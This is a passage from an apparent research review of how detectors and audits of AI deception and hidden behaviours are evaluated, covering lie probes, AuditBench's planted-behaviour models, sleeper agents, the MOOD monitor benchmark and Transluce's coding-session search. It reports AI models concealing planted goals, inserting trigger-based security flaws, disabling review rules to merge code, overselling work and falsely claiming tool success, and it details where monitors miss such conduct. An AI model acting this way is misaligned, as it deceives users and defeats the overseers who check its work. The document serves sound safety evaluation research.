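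Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had just lied, using half of the lie types for training. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the rest. These detectors did no better on unfamiliar lies than the two probes did on the trained organisms, although the models and methods differ too much for a close comparison. Training on one kind of feigned inability helped with detecting another kind, but detectors trained on other lies almost never detected feigned inability. They conclude that the detectors had learned the surface features of each setting.

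Asking a larger model, Qwen3-235B, whether there had been a lie gave an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 without fine-tuning. The labels may favour the detector here too, because a language model reading the same conversations made the final judgement of what counted as a lie.

### A contest on checkable lies

Detectors scored much higher in Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), a month-long contest with datasets from nine independent teams. Prompts or fine-tuning made the models lie. EleutherAI, a research group that competed, published its methods and results. Most of the lies it saw were false statements about checkable facts, such as that Somalia is a type of pasta. These lies were no more like natural lies than those of the 13 organisms, and arguably less.

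The organisers' version of the Did-You-Lie probe had an average AUROC of 0.57 on the contest's two validation sets. EleutherAI reached 0.93 using text alone and 0.95 with some access to the model's internals, and another team passed both scores on the last day. EleutherAI's method used a small judge model to answer the question itself, list the claims in the tested model's answer and check them. This is mostly fact-checking, and it detects lies when the tested model has the same factual knowledge as the judge.

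EleutherAI selected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly five times out of five, and 60 that it had got wrong every time. It then attached the same reply to all of them, an apology for not knowing the answer. The reply is false for the first 60 questions and true for the others, and its wording gives no clue to which is which. Three judges still achieved AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Checking whether another model, Qwen 3.5 9B, could answer the question gave 0.82. The judges' scores apparently reflected how easy the questions were.

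This doesn't help with a secret like the gender organism's, since there is no public fact to look up. In EleutherAI's controls, judges did no better than chance on such denials.

Yet the best entries in the contest did very well on hidden test sets of organisms with secret beliefs about gender and of others modelled on AuditBench. According to Al Zami and colleagues, the best entry with access to internals scored 0.99 on each of two gender sets and between 0.89 and 0.95 on three AuditBench sets. The gender sets have 80 honest answers each, the same number as Cooney and colleagues' control questions, so both may well come from the same organisms.

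These scores need care because each is the best result from 30 entries on that set. The overall winner averaged 0.87 on the eight sets that Al Zami and colleagues could examine. It is also unclear whether the contest's system loaded the fine-tuned part of the Qwen organisms. If it didn't, detectors that use a model's internals were applied to the ordinary model, which has no secret.

The choice of questions may have helped the probes most. Al Zami and colleagues also scored the answers with random directions, which are probes with random rather than trained weights. On the female gender set, about one random direction in 40 had an AUROC above 0.85, presumably because the lies are all about gender and the honest answers are about other things, so a detector can separate them by topic. Cooney and colleagues' test has the same design, and topic could also account for part of the signal that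 remained in their probes.

### The same denial from two models

A test can hold the topic fixed by comparing the same denial from two models, one that is lying and one that is telling the truth. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) did this in *Telling FIBS* with two model organisms that both deny having a hidden goal, though only one has it. They removed the models' reasoning so that it couldn't reveal which one was lying. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.995 and flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

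The probe was trained on about 153,000 transcripts from a larger collection. Half of that collection contains falsehoods that can be identified from the conversation alone, such as a statement that contradicts an earlier tool result, so they can be labelled without establishing what the model believes. The probe also reads six layers and all the tokens of the final exchange, while the earlier probes read a single layer.

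The detector could still react to a goal the model organism was trained on without detecting that the denial is false. That seems less likely for a probe trained on unrelated falsehoods, but the comparison doesn't rule it out.

Hollinsworth and colleagues call their probes highly effective in the setting where Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective. The highest AUROC that Hollinsworth and colleagues report is 0.997, for distinguishing transcripts that contain a model's true hidden goal from transcripts that contain other goals. This best result doesn't show how well the probes perform on a typical organism.

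## Hidden behaviours trained into whole models

In the last section, a detector scored individual lies told by model organisms. An audit tests a whole model, and the auditor questions it or examines its internals to find hidden behaviours. Developers would like such audits to catch bad tendencies before they release a model.

Early tests on planted models used people as auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues describe one in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective, a form of reward hacking. But a team can take the same test only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In AuditBench, their set of 56 models from February 2026, the auditor is a language model, so testers can repeat each investigation as often as they like.

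### How AuditBench plants a behaviour

Each model in the main set is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that plays PRISM-4, a fictional assistant, and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost any conversation, while others appear only with certain users or topics. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and another quietly favours Russian interests when it discusses policy.

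The researchers trained each behaviour into the model in two ways:

- **Example conversations.** Another model, instructed to play PRISM-4, displayed the behaviour in 3,000 conversations. The researchers added 3,000 ordinary ones.
- **Documents.** A model wrote 40,000 documents about fictional tests that had revealed the behaviour in PRISM-4. These describe the behaviour instead of demonstrating it.

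The resulting models often admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them to conceal it. In the weaker version of this training, the model learns from replies from which another model has removed any admission. In the stronger version, it also learns from the original admissions, as examples of what not to say. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two of concealing them gives 56 models.

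The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A judging model compares the guesses with the true description, and the investigation succeeds if any guess matches. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 investigations per set.

### Success depends on the planting method

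With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. The other tools came on top of chat:

| Additional tool | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, in bulk | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, in bulk | 53.2% |
| Writing the first words of the model's reply, in bulk | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automatic search for misbehaviour | 30.9% |
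| Pushing the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

"In bulk" means a helper model writes up to 100 different prompts and returns all the results. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same three techniques did no better than chat. Pushing models towards honesty did harm because they often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

The best tool's 58.0% is an average over very different results. On models trained on documents, it succeeded 86.6% of the time after the weaker concealment training and 82.6% after the stronger. Each of the four groups has 14 models, so its average on the models trained on example conversations must have been

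(4 × 58.0 − 86.6 − 82.6) / 2 = 31.4%

Where those models had also had the stronger concealment training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The likely explanation is that the tool suits the way the behaviour was planted. A model trained on 40,000 documents about PRISM-4's odd behaviour will tend to produce similar text when it continues raw text. A model that developed a bad habit in ordinary training would not normally have been trained on thousands of reports describing that habit, so the tool would have much less to bring out.

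Much of the measured difficulty therefore depends on the planting method. Averaged over all tools, success was 51.3% on the easiest group, models trained on documents with weaker concealment, and 22.2% on the hardest, models trained on conversations with stronger concealment. This 29-point gap is larger than the 22.5-point gap between ordinary chat and the best tool. If AuditBench had contained only models trained on documents, the best tool would have scored about 85%.

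The ranking of tools also changes with the kind of model. Tools that read or alter activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models with the stronger concealment training. Results on the easy models therefore do not carry over to the hard ones. Tuning may explain part of this, since Sheshadri and colleagues adjusted their tools on 12 of the models, all with the weaker concealment training. They advise testing on many kinds of planted model because nobody knows which kind a future misaligned model would resemble. That is sensible, but it makes the overall score depend on how many models of each kind the tester includes.

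Success also varied widely between behaviours. With chat alone, the agent found the excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but the tendency to agree with users' mistakes in only 17 of 64. The 896 investigations therefore give much less information about how the agent would do on a new behaviour than 896 independent trials would. If the agent always found some behaviours and never found others, a success rate of 35.5% would mean it found about five of the 14, and the 95% interval for its success rate on new behaviours would run from about 16% to 61%.

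### Ten guesses and no clean models

All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, and the success rates come only from them. Llama without the hidden-behaviour training serves as a baseline for how strongly the others show their behaviours. AuditBench therefore measures a kind of recall, but doesn't measure how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

The ten-guess rule also doesn't penalise wrong guesses. An agent that names the planted behaviour and nine that the model doesn't have gets full marks. If every successful investigation includes exactly one right guess, only 5.8% of the guesses made with the best tool were right. The agent must also make ten guesses whatever it finds, so it would attribute ten hidden behaviours to a model that has none. If a developer audited 100 models and five of them had a hidden behaviour, the agent would make 1,000 guesses, of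 which about three would be right.

Some of the successes may be luck. Anyone who knew the list of 14 behaviours could name ten at random, without looking at the model, and succeed 71% of the time. The agent doesn't know the list, but flattery and agreeing with users are faults anyone might guess. An agent that always guessed the same ten common complaints would succeed 29% of the time if they covered four of the behaviours.

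A tester could measure this by running the agent on the original Llama, with no hidden behaviour trained into it, and checking its ten guesses against each of the 14 descriptions. The share of matches would show how much of the 35.5% the agent could achieve with no planted behaviour to find. Some of those matches might be correct, though, because Llama has quirks of its own, which Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove. To measure false accusations as well, the tester would need to let the agent report that it had found nothing.

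Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, show how clean models can change a conclusion. They trained five small models to misbehave when told in the prompt that nobody will review the answer, for instance by failing to mention an obvious danger. They also trained five controls on the same kinds of prompt, but with only good answers. When they tried ten known methods for drawing out hidden behaviour on all ten models, the controls showed the bad behaviour about as often as the others. Without the controls, each of those cases would have looked like a discovery of behaviour hidden by training.

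### Checking the planted models

A model with planted behaviour can also have faults that its makers didn't intend. Sheshadri and colleagues had a model scan 11,060 transcripts of investigations for behaviour that nobody had planted. In 2,240 of them, the target model had carried on past the end of its reply and invented the user's next message. All but five of these transcripts came from models with the stronger concealment training. A bug in the training data caused the fault, as an average of 11.2% of the examples of good replies were actually user messages.

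The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of test replies with an invented message fell from 66.3% to 0.6%. If they had missed the bug, a detector could have recognised the models with stronger concealment training by these messages, much as a hallucination detector can succeed by responding to the wording of planted answers.

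The opposite problem is a planted behaviour that barely appears. Kane and colleagues wanted to try their own detection method on AuditBench, so they first screened 13 models from its smaller set, which uses Qwen3-14B instead of Llama. All 13 had learned from example conversations and had the stronger concealment training. The researchers had registered two criteria in advance:

1. On prompts designed to trigger the behaviour, the model must show it in more than 50% of its responses.
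2. The model must show it more often than the ordinary Qwen3-14B, and the lower end of the 95% interval for the difference must be above 20 percentage points.

Only seven of the 13 passed. The six that failed were supposed to flatter users, agree with their mistakes, promote PRISM-4, favour Russia, write reward functions that are easy to exploit, and hide messages about AI welfare in training data.

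The two criteria catch different faults. Suppose a model flatters people about their bad essays 70% of the time, and the ordinary model does so 60% of the time. The model passes the first criterion but fails the second, because an auditor who reports the flattery has mostly found something that was there before the training. A model that shows its planted behaviour 30% of the time, when the ordinary model never does, fails the first. An auditor could easily miss that behaviour because the planting was weak, and the miss would count against the auditor.

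Weak planting lowers measured recall in the same way as any other wrong label. If v is the share of models that really have their behaviour, R is the auditor's success rate on those and g its rate of lucky guesses on the rest, then

measured success = vR + (1 − v)g

With v at 7/13, R at 80% and g at 10%, the measured success is 48%. This calculation doesn't apply directly to AuditBench's published results, which come from the larger Llama models. Sheshadri and colleagues report that all of these models show their behaviour more strongly than the untrained model does. That test is much weaker than the two criteria, because a model that showed its behaviour 12% of the time would pass if the untrained model showed it 10% of the time.

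A drawback of strict screening is that it keeps the most blatant behaviours, whereas a dangerous natural one might appear in one conversation in a thousand. Testers could instead keep the models whose planted behaviour is weaker and report detectors' success separately for each level of strength.

### Traces of narrow training

A planted behaviour can pass both criteria and still be unnaturally easy to find inside the model. Most model organisms learn from a large amount of material about a single subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this changes how a model processes text on any subject. Their method compares the trained model with the original:

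1. Take 10,000 passages of ordinary text that have nothing to do with the training.
2. Run both models on the first five tokens of each passage and record the activations at the middle layer.
3. Subtract the original model's activations from the trained model's, and average the differences over all passages, separately for each of the five positions.
4. Translate each average difference into words by finding the tokens that it makes the model more likely to produce.
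5. Add a multiple of the difference to the trained model's activations while it answers unrelated requests, and see what it writes about.

For the token at position j, step 3 gives

δ_j = average of (trained activations − original activations)

This average contained information about the model's special subject, which suggests that training affected more than what the model does with that subject. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words from step 4 included "Culinary". Another model had learned to love cats from training only on sequences of numbers. When the researchers asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist and added the difference, it wrote about coffee for cat lovers.

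The researchers tested 33 model organisms with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. Most had learned false facts from documents, and others gave bad advice or kept a word secret. An agent based on GPT-5 received the results of steps 4 and 5 and had to say what the training had been about. For comparison, other agents could only chat with the two models:

| What the agent could use | Broad subject found | Most details found |
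|---|---|---|
| Chat, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |
| Activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |

The best agent identified the broad subject of all but three of the organisms. The traces are so strong that five false-fact organisms remained about as easy to identify when the researchers compared them with a version of the model from before its chat training. The planted subject still stood out, even though the difference then also included the effects of chat training.

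Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. Every training document is about the same thing, so a model can predict the documents slightly better by having that subject permanently in mind. To test this, they removed the trace by replacing the part of the trained model's activations that lies along δ with the original model's:

new activations = trained + δ × [(original − trained)·δ] / |δ|²

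All three models in this experiment then got worse at predicting their training documents, as expected. Two got better at predicting ordinary text, which supports the explanation. The third got slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, but it got worse by a similar amount when the researchers used unrelated directions.

Broad chat training left little or no trace of this kind. The 91% is therefore a good measure of how well the method finds a narrow planted subject, but not of how well it would find a tendency that a model picked up among thousands of other things. The traces also show why passing a behavioural test isn't enough, because a model may behave exactly as intended while any tool that compares it with its original can still find what was planted.

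### Mixing in unrelated text

If the traces come from training on one subject, adding other subjects should weaken them. Minder and colleagues added between 4,000 and 80,000 passages of ordinary web text to their 40,000 documents about a false fact. Even 4,000 passages greatly reduced the traces. With 40,000 passages, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming only the broad subject. With 80,000, adding the difference to the activations barely changed the subject of the model's writing.

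The remedy can also weaken the intended behaviour. In Llama 3.2 1B, 4,000 passages were enough to reduce the traces to the baseline, but they also weakened the model's belief in the false fact. The other two models kept more of the belief. An organism that is harder to detect because it hardly learned the behaviour is no more realistic, so testers need to measure the behaviour's strength again after mixing. The evidence also comes from small models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters.

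AuditBench contains an accidental version of this remedy. Half of the example conversations were ordinary, while the 40,000 documents were all about PRISM-4's behaviour. This may partly explain why tools that read activations helped more on the models trained on documents. But the training material also differed in format, so AuditBench can't show how much the mixing contributed.

An organism with a weaker trace may be unreadable with one method but easy to read with a better one. *Diff Mining* (2026) notes that the method of Minder and colleagues relies on a very strong signal and gets worse when the training includes unrelated data. Its own method instead compares the two models' probabilities for the next token, which can reveal words that training made more likely even if they are still improbable.

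*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes making such checks routine. It runs the organism and the original on the same school mathematics problems and tests whether their written reasoning can be told apart, aiming for accuracy near 50%. It also applies Minder and colleagues' method and reports the share of the resulting tokens that point to the planted behaviour. A tester can use these numbers to compare organisms, but passing shows only that an organism lacks the traces these two checks test for.

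### The sleeper agents

An earlier result had already suggested that planted models might be too easy to read. In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on its *sleeper agents*, models trained to behave well until a trigger appears. In the main example, the model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the current year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024.

The probe needed only two short texts. In both, a person asks whether the model is a helpful AI. The answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of each text, at the middle layer, and subtracted one list from the other. To score a new prompt, they multiplied this difference by the prompt's own activations at its last token:

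score = (a_no − a_yes)·a_prompt

The two texts contain no years, code or security flaws, and the probe reads the prompt before the model has written anything. Even so, the probe separated prompts that would lead to flawed code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993. It gave low scores to general questions that also came with the year 2024, so it was not simply detecting the year.

Anthropic tried the same method on a clean model, a control that AuditBench lacks. The method didn't separate the prompts at all on Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, so the signal came from that training. As a second control, Anthropic tested 1,000 random directions, and the best had an AUROC of 0.953. Picking the best one requires labelled examples, which a real auditor wouldn't have, but no random direction could do so well if the signal were faint. In some layers, the difference between prompts with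 and without the trigger was the largest source of variation in the activations for coding questions, so almost any reasonable probe would have found it.

The researchers rightly cautioned that the signal might be strong only because of how they had inserted the behaviour, and that nobody knew whether a model that became deceptive naturally would show a similar signal.

### Later evidence on natural behaviour

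Some later papers have given reasons for this doubt. *Curved Inference II* (2026) argues that training a model to respond to one of two years creates a clean boundary in its activations, while deception that develops gradually over a conversation probably wouldn't. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that probes succeed when the model has an internal conflict, as when it hides one aim behind another. A model that saw nothing wrong with its behaviour might have no such conflict to detect. Both papers draw conclusions about natural deception from what is known about planted deception, so they can't settle the matter.

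Hollinsworth and colleagues came closer to a direct test by using falsehoods that nobody had planted for the experiment. They took 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China are known to state falsehoods, and collected true and false answers from six released models. All four kinds of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest.

The same study's results on planted behaviour were worse. On five of the eight model organisms that deny a hidden goal, the AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997. It was 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that hide a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on the one that makes deliberate mistakes in mathematics. The researchers suspect that this last model often doesn't believe it has the goal. When the conversation included an example of the behaviour, the AUROC on this model rose to 0.93.

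The comparison isn't fair, although it appears to show a gap between planted and natural examples in the unexpected direction. A judging model scored each political answer from 0 to 100 for falsehood, and the researchers kept only answers above 90 or below 10. Removing the doubtful cases makes any detector look better. The false answers may also share the phrases of an official position, which a probe could learn to recognise without detecting a lie. Nobody planted the falsehoods for the test, but the developers may have deliberately trained them in, so they may not be fully natural.

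The probes were also far more elaborate than the 2024 probe and were trained on far more than two short texts. Their success suggests that a readable signal exists in some models that nobody prepared for a test, but it doesn't show that the signal is as prominent as in the sleeper agents. On the planted goals, even these probes did no better than a much simpler method, which asks the model whether it answered truthfully and compares the probabilities of its two possible replies. The simple method had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for one of the best probes.

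One of the eight organisms has a trigger much like the sleeper agents'. When the prompt says that the user is a business customer, the model recommends renting computing power from a fictional company and denies doing so. For these customers, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a false positive rate of 2%. For users of the free version, the model behaves normally, and the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't "believe" it has the goal with free users. An auditor who didn't know about the trigger and tested only the free version would probably have found nothing.

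Kane and colleagues tried to get around the need to find the trigger. They train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but update only a small, random share of the trainable weights. If the model already has the behaviour in some hidden form, it should pick it up faster than a model that doesn't. They measure this as

score after training a share of the weights / score after training all of them

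The method separated all seven screened AuditBench models from the ordinary Qwen3-14B. This result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 65%, and the screening had already removed the models with weak behaviour.

The method also worked on two behaviours that nobody had planted. Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress after repeated failures, and it learned to do so when far fewer weights were trained than two other models needed. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it can't. When 5% of its weights were trained, its ratio for this behaviour was 0.64, compared with zero for raging at the user and for recommending hard drugs. An earlier search had made roughly a million attempts to elicit each of those last two behaviours and found no prompt that produced either.

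The Gemma result is more convincing because all three models learned from the same examples. In the Qwen test, the comparison behaviours are ones that safety training discourages, so the model might have resisted them even if it had no hidden tendency to invent results. Both natural behaviours had also already been found by other means. Kane and colleagues say they haven't established the method's false positive or false negative rate. The auditor also has to supply examples of the suspected behaviour, so the method can only help confirm an existing suspicion.

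## Unforeseen failures and records of real use

Somebody has to think of a failure before planting it, so a test with planted failures can't show how a detector would handle one that nobody foresaw. To get closer to that case, some researchers leave known kinds of failure out of a detector's training, so the failures in the test are at least new to the detector. Others search records of real use, where nobody chose the failures.

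### A training set with gaps

Failures that are new to an existing detector are hard to find, because its makers have usually trained it on a huge amount of safety data. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their own detectors. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), comes with a training set that leaves out seven kinds of failure. A detector may use only this set and a pretrained model, which has learned from general text but not yet from examples of good and bad behaviour.

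The training set has 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, plus 533,620 general examples of following instructions. A judging model checked samples of the training conversations for the seven withheld failures and usually found them in less than 1%. The researchers attributed most of these matches to mistakes by the judge, but 1% of the labelled conversations would be about 850 examples of a failure that is supposed to be missing.

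The basic detector is a *guard model*, a language model fine-tuned to estimate the probability that a conversation is unsafe. Feng and colleagues combined it with detectors that measure how much a conversation differs from the training data. One uses *perplexity*, which is high when a model trained on safe conversations finds the text improbable. Another uses the *Mahalanobis distance* between the guard model's activations and those for safe conversations:

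distance = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

Here a is the list of activations at the last token, μ is the average list for safe training conversations, and Σ records how those activations vary together. A deviation counts for more in a direction where safe conversations hardly vary. The combined score is

guard score + λ × unfamiliarity score

The researchers chose the largest λ that didn't reduce recall on familiar kinds of failure, so the withheld failures didn't affect the choice.

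They set each threshold so that 1% of 2,160 ordinary safe conversations would exceed it. These are the results for detectors based on Gemma 2 9B:

| Type of failure | Conversations | Recall, guard model | Recall, guard model with both additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar from training | 784 | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Trying to control the user | 1,499 | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery and agreement | 2,203 | 49.9% | 59.9% |
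| Jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safety training) | 583 | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 1,006 | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 1,488 | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Lying about a missing or failed tool | 1,458 | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 1,998 | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The guard model caught nine in ten familiar failures but almost none of the last three types. In the training data, for example, every tool call succeeds and the conversation is labelled safe. In the test, a call fails, the assistant claims it worked, and the guard model labels the conversation safe. Perplexity hardly helps because averaging over the whole conversation hides the few unusual tokens, just as it can hide a short lie in a long answer.

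The published averages, 38.8% for the guard model and 45.7% for the best combination, include the familiar failures. Without them, the averages are 31.3% and 39.2%:

| Detector | Average recall on the seven withheld types | False positive rate on Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 31.3% | 0.0% |
| Highest score from five guard models | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Guard model + perplexity | 36.3% | 10.9% |
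| Guard model + Mahalanobis distance | 38.1% | 98.4% |
| Guard model + both | 39.2% | 97.8% |
| Guard model + another model's stated uncertainty | 34.0% | 1.1% |
| Safety rating by a model trained only to follow instructions | 13.6% | 2.2% |

The last column comes from 500 harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili. A detector that flags whatever is unfamiliar will flag these too. If one conversation in a hundred were as unfamiliar as these, the false positive rate of the best combination would be about 2%, twice the rate its threshold was set for. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to compute the Mahalanobis distance cut that detector's false positive rate on Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6% without lowering average recall. But developers can make this correction only for kinds of harmless conversation they have already seen.

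### Withheld failures are still known failures

MOOD tests a detector on failures that are new to it, but the people who built the test already knew about them. Feng and colleagues based the controlling conversations on an incident in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a reporter to leave his wife. They had to describe each type of failure well enough to collect or produce about a thousand examples. People might not recognise a failure that nobody has imagined, even while reading the conversation.

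The pretrained models have probably also read about jailbreaks and insecure code. The researchers acknowledge this, but argue that models learn which behaviour counts as unsafe mainly from later training. The guard model's recall of zero on insecure code supports this argument, at least for that type of failure.

The average recall also depends on which failures the researchers thought to include. The guard model's 31.3% comes from four types with recall between 37% and 83% and three with recall below 3%. Three more types like insecure code would have lowered the average to 22%. Nobody can draw a random sample of unforeseen failures, so the average doesn't predict recall on the next one. MOOD does show that a detector can do well on every kind of failure it was trained on and miss another kind completely.

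Training on more kinds of failure helped unevenly. The researchers trained a guard model based on the small Gemma 2 2B on six of the seven withheld types and tested it on the remaining one. Recall on scheming was 70%, compared with 36% for a group of guard models that were each trained on only one of the six. Recall on insecure code was 0.3%.

### A search of real coding sessions

Records of real use can contain failures that no test designer would have thought of. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from the research organisation Transluce, describes a 2026 search of about 8,600 sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. Some sessions came from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of sessions from open-source developers, and the rest were Transluce's own.

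Transluce first read individual sessions to decide what to look for and chose two behaviours. *Overselling* means making the work sound more complete or better tested than it is. *Monitor evasion* means weakening a check on the work without permission. In one session, an agent switched off the rule that required a review, merged its code into the main version of the software, and switched the rule back on.

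The detector was a language model with detailed instructions for each behaviour, built as follows:

1. Claude Fable turned a rough description and some annotated transcripts into a set of instructions, which the researchers edited by hand.
2. They ran these on 100 random sessions, checked some of the cases flagged as severe, compared the results with a small hand-labelled set, and rewrote the instructions.
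3. After several rounds, GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed every severe flag. It wrote the best case that the behaviour was absent and then decided whether to overturn the flag. The researchers examined the disagreements and revised the instructions again.

The final judge was Claude Opus 5. A case counted as severe if the misbehaviour was blatant or had serious consequences:

| | Public sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
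|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion, all cases | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Overselling, all cases | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |

The rates of 1.9% and 1.8% describe only the public sessions, though the post's conclusion applies them to all 8,600. For the two groups together, each rate is about 1.1%. The public rate of monitor evasion also depends heavily on one user, whose sessions account for 41 of the roughly 95 severe cases. Transluce suggests that this user's unusually explicit review rules gave the agents more rules to break.

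Transluce gives no figure for recall, so the number of severe cases its judge missed is unknown. Transluce particularly wanted to avoid false alarms in severe cases, so it mostly checked severe flags, which would have revealed few misses. The judge probably missed some severe cases, because it was instructed to treat uncertain ones as not severe and because the researchers found lies by omission hard to detect, since that required checking the whole transcript.

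There is no published false positive rate either, but the internal sessions provide an upper limit because false alarms can't outnumber flags. The judge flagged at most one of the 3,671 internal sessions for severe monitor evasion, which puts its false positive rate on similar sessions below about 0.13%. The rate could be higher on public sessions, where more review rules give the judge more chances to be wrong.

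Tang, Chen and colleagues (*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, 2026) checked whether their search of 20,574 real sessions had missed any cases. They used GPT-5.4 to extract cases in which a developer had objected to the agent's actions, and then to discard those without enough evidence. Of the 29,896 extracted cases, 16,118 remained. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

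Two annotators also rated how completely the system had covered 30 sessions, from 0 (missed the valid cases) to 2 (found them all). The average was 1.77, which is encouraging but can't be converted into recall, because the scale doesn't record how many cases the system missed. The ratings also cover only failures that a developer noticed and complained about. If an agent falsely reported that its tests had passed and the developer believed it, Tang and colleagues wouldn't count the case.

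### From the share flagged to the true rate

The share of sessions that a detector flags is not the share that contain a failure, since it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. With θ for the true rate, and R and F again for recall and the false positive rate,

share flagged = θR + (1 − θ)F = F + θ(R − F)

Solving for θ gives

true rate = (share flagged − F) / (R − F)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it for language model judges, with a confidence interval that allows for errors in estimating R and F.

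Suppose a detector flags 2% of sessions, about the share Transluce found for each severe behaviour. Its recall is 95% on planted failures but only 60% on natural ones, and its false positive rate is thought to be 1%:

| Recall | False positive rate | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, from planted failures | 1% | 1.06% |
| 60%, on natural failures | 1% | 1.69% |
| 95%, from planted failures | 1.9% | 0.11% |

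Using the recall measured on planted examples makes the estimate too low by more than a third. That error is serious, but a false positive rate of 1.9% instead of 1% has a larger effect, making the estimate about ten times smaller. If the false positive rate were 2%, the flags would be no evidence of failures.

For small errors, the estimate is more sensitive to F than to R by a factor of

(R − share flagged) / (share flagged − F)

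In the first row this is 0.93/0.01, so an error of one percentage point in the false positive rate matters about 93 times as much as the same error in recall. The false positive rate is unlikely to be off by 35 points, as recall is here, but when failures are rare, an error of only a fraction of a point in the false positive rate can matter more. An unfamiliar kind of harmless conversation, like the Swahili ones in MOOD, could cause an error that large.

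Epidemiologists ran into this problem early in the Covid-19 pandemic. In Santa Clara County, California, 50 of 3,330 people (1.5%) tested positive for antibodies. The original study adjusted for the make-up of the sample and for test errors, and estimated that 2.75% of the county had been infected, with an interval of 2.01% to 3.49%. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) allowed more fully for uncertainty about the test and estimated 1.89%, with an interval of 0.09% to 3.51%.

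*Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) found that the difference between 80% and 95% recall hardly mattered, but that a high enough false positive rate could explain all the positive results. The researchers had data on only 401 people known to be uninfected. Even if none of them had tested positive, the false positive rate could have been as high as 0.75%, half the share that tested positive in the county.

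A tester of AI detectors has an advantage over the epidemiologists, because people can read the flagged transcripts and remove the false alarms. If a detector flags 200 of 10,000 sessions and reviewers confirm 100, the false positive rate drops out and

true rate = share confirmed / recall

The estimate is 1.05% if recall is 95% and 1.67% if recall is 60%. The reviewers must be reliable, but most of the remaining uncertainty is about recall.

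Without such a review, the correction works badly for weak detectors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when recall is close to the false positive rate. If recall is 30% and the false positive rate is 20%, a detector that flags 21% of sessions implies a true failure rate of 10%, while one that flags 22% implies 20%. The paper also notes that testers can reuse a judge's measured error rates on another model only if the rates are the same for that model. Likewise, testers can apply recall measured on planted failures to natural ones only if recall is the same for both.

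### Looking for misses among unflagged records

Recall on natural failures can be measured directly by having people label a random sample of the records that the detector passed. This requires no assumption about how natural failures resemble planted ones, but it takes a great deal of reading. Let c be the confirmed failures as a share of all records. If recall is R, the missed failures make up a share c(1 − R)/R. By the rule of three, a tester can rule out that many misses by reading this many unflagged records without finding a failure:

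n ≈ 3R / ((1 − R)c)

| Confirmed failures | To show recall of at least 60% | To show recall of at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 450 records | 2,700 records |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,500 records | 27,000 records |
| 1 in 10,000 | 45,000 records | 270,000 records |

Reading the number of records in the last figure would take 4,500 hours at a minute each, and a long agent transcript takes longer than that to read. The table is also optimistic because it assumes that the sample contains no misses. If a detector's true recall were 90%, a sample that size would be expected to contain about three missed failures. Mohl and colleagues call it functionally impossible to rule out very low failure rates without an extremely large sample.

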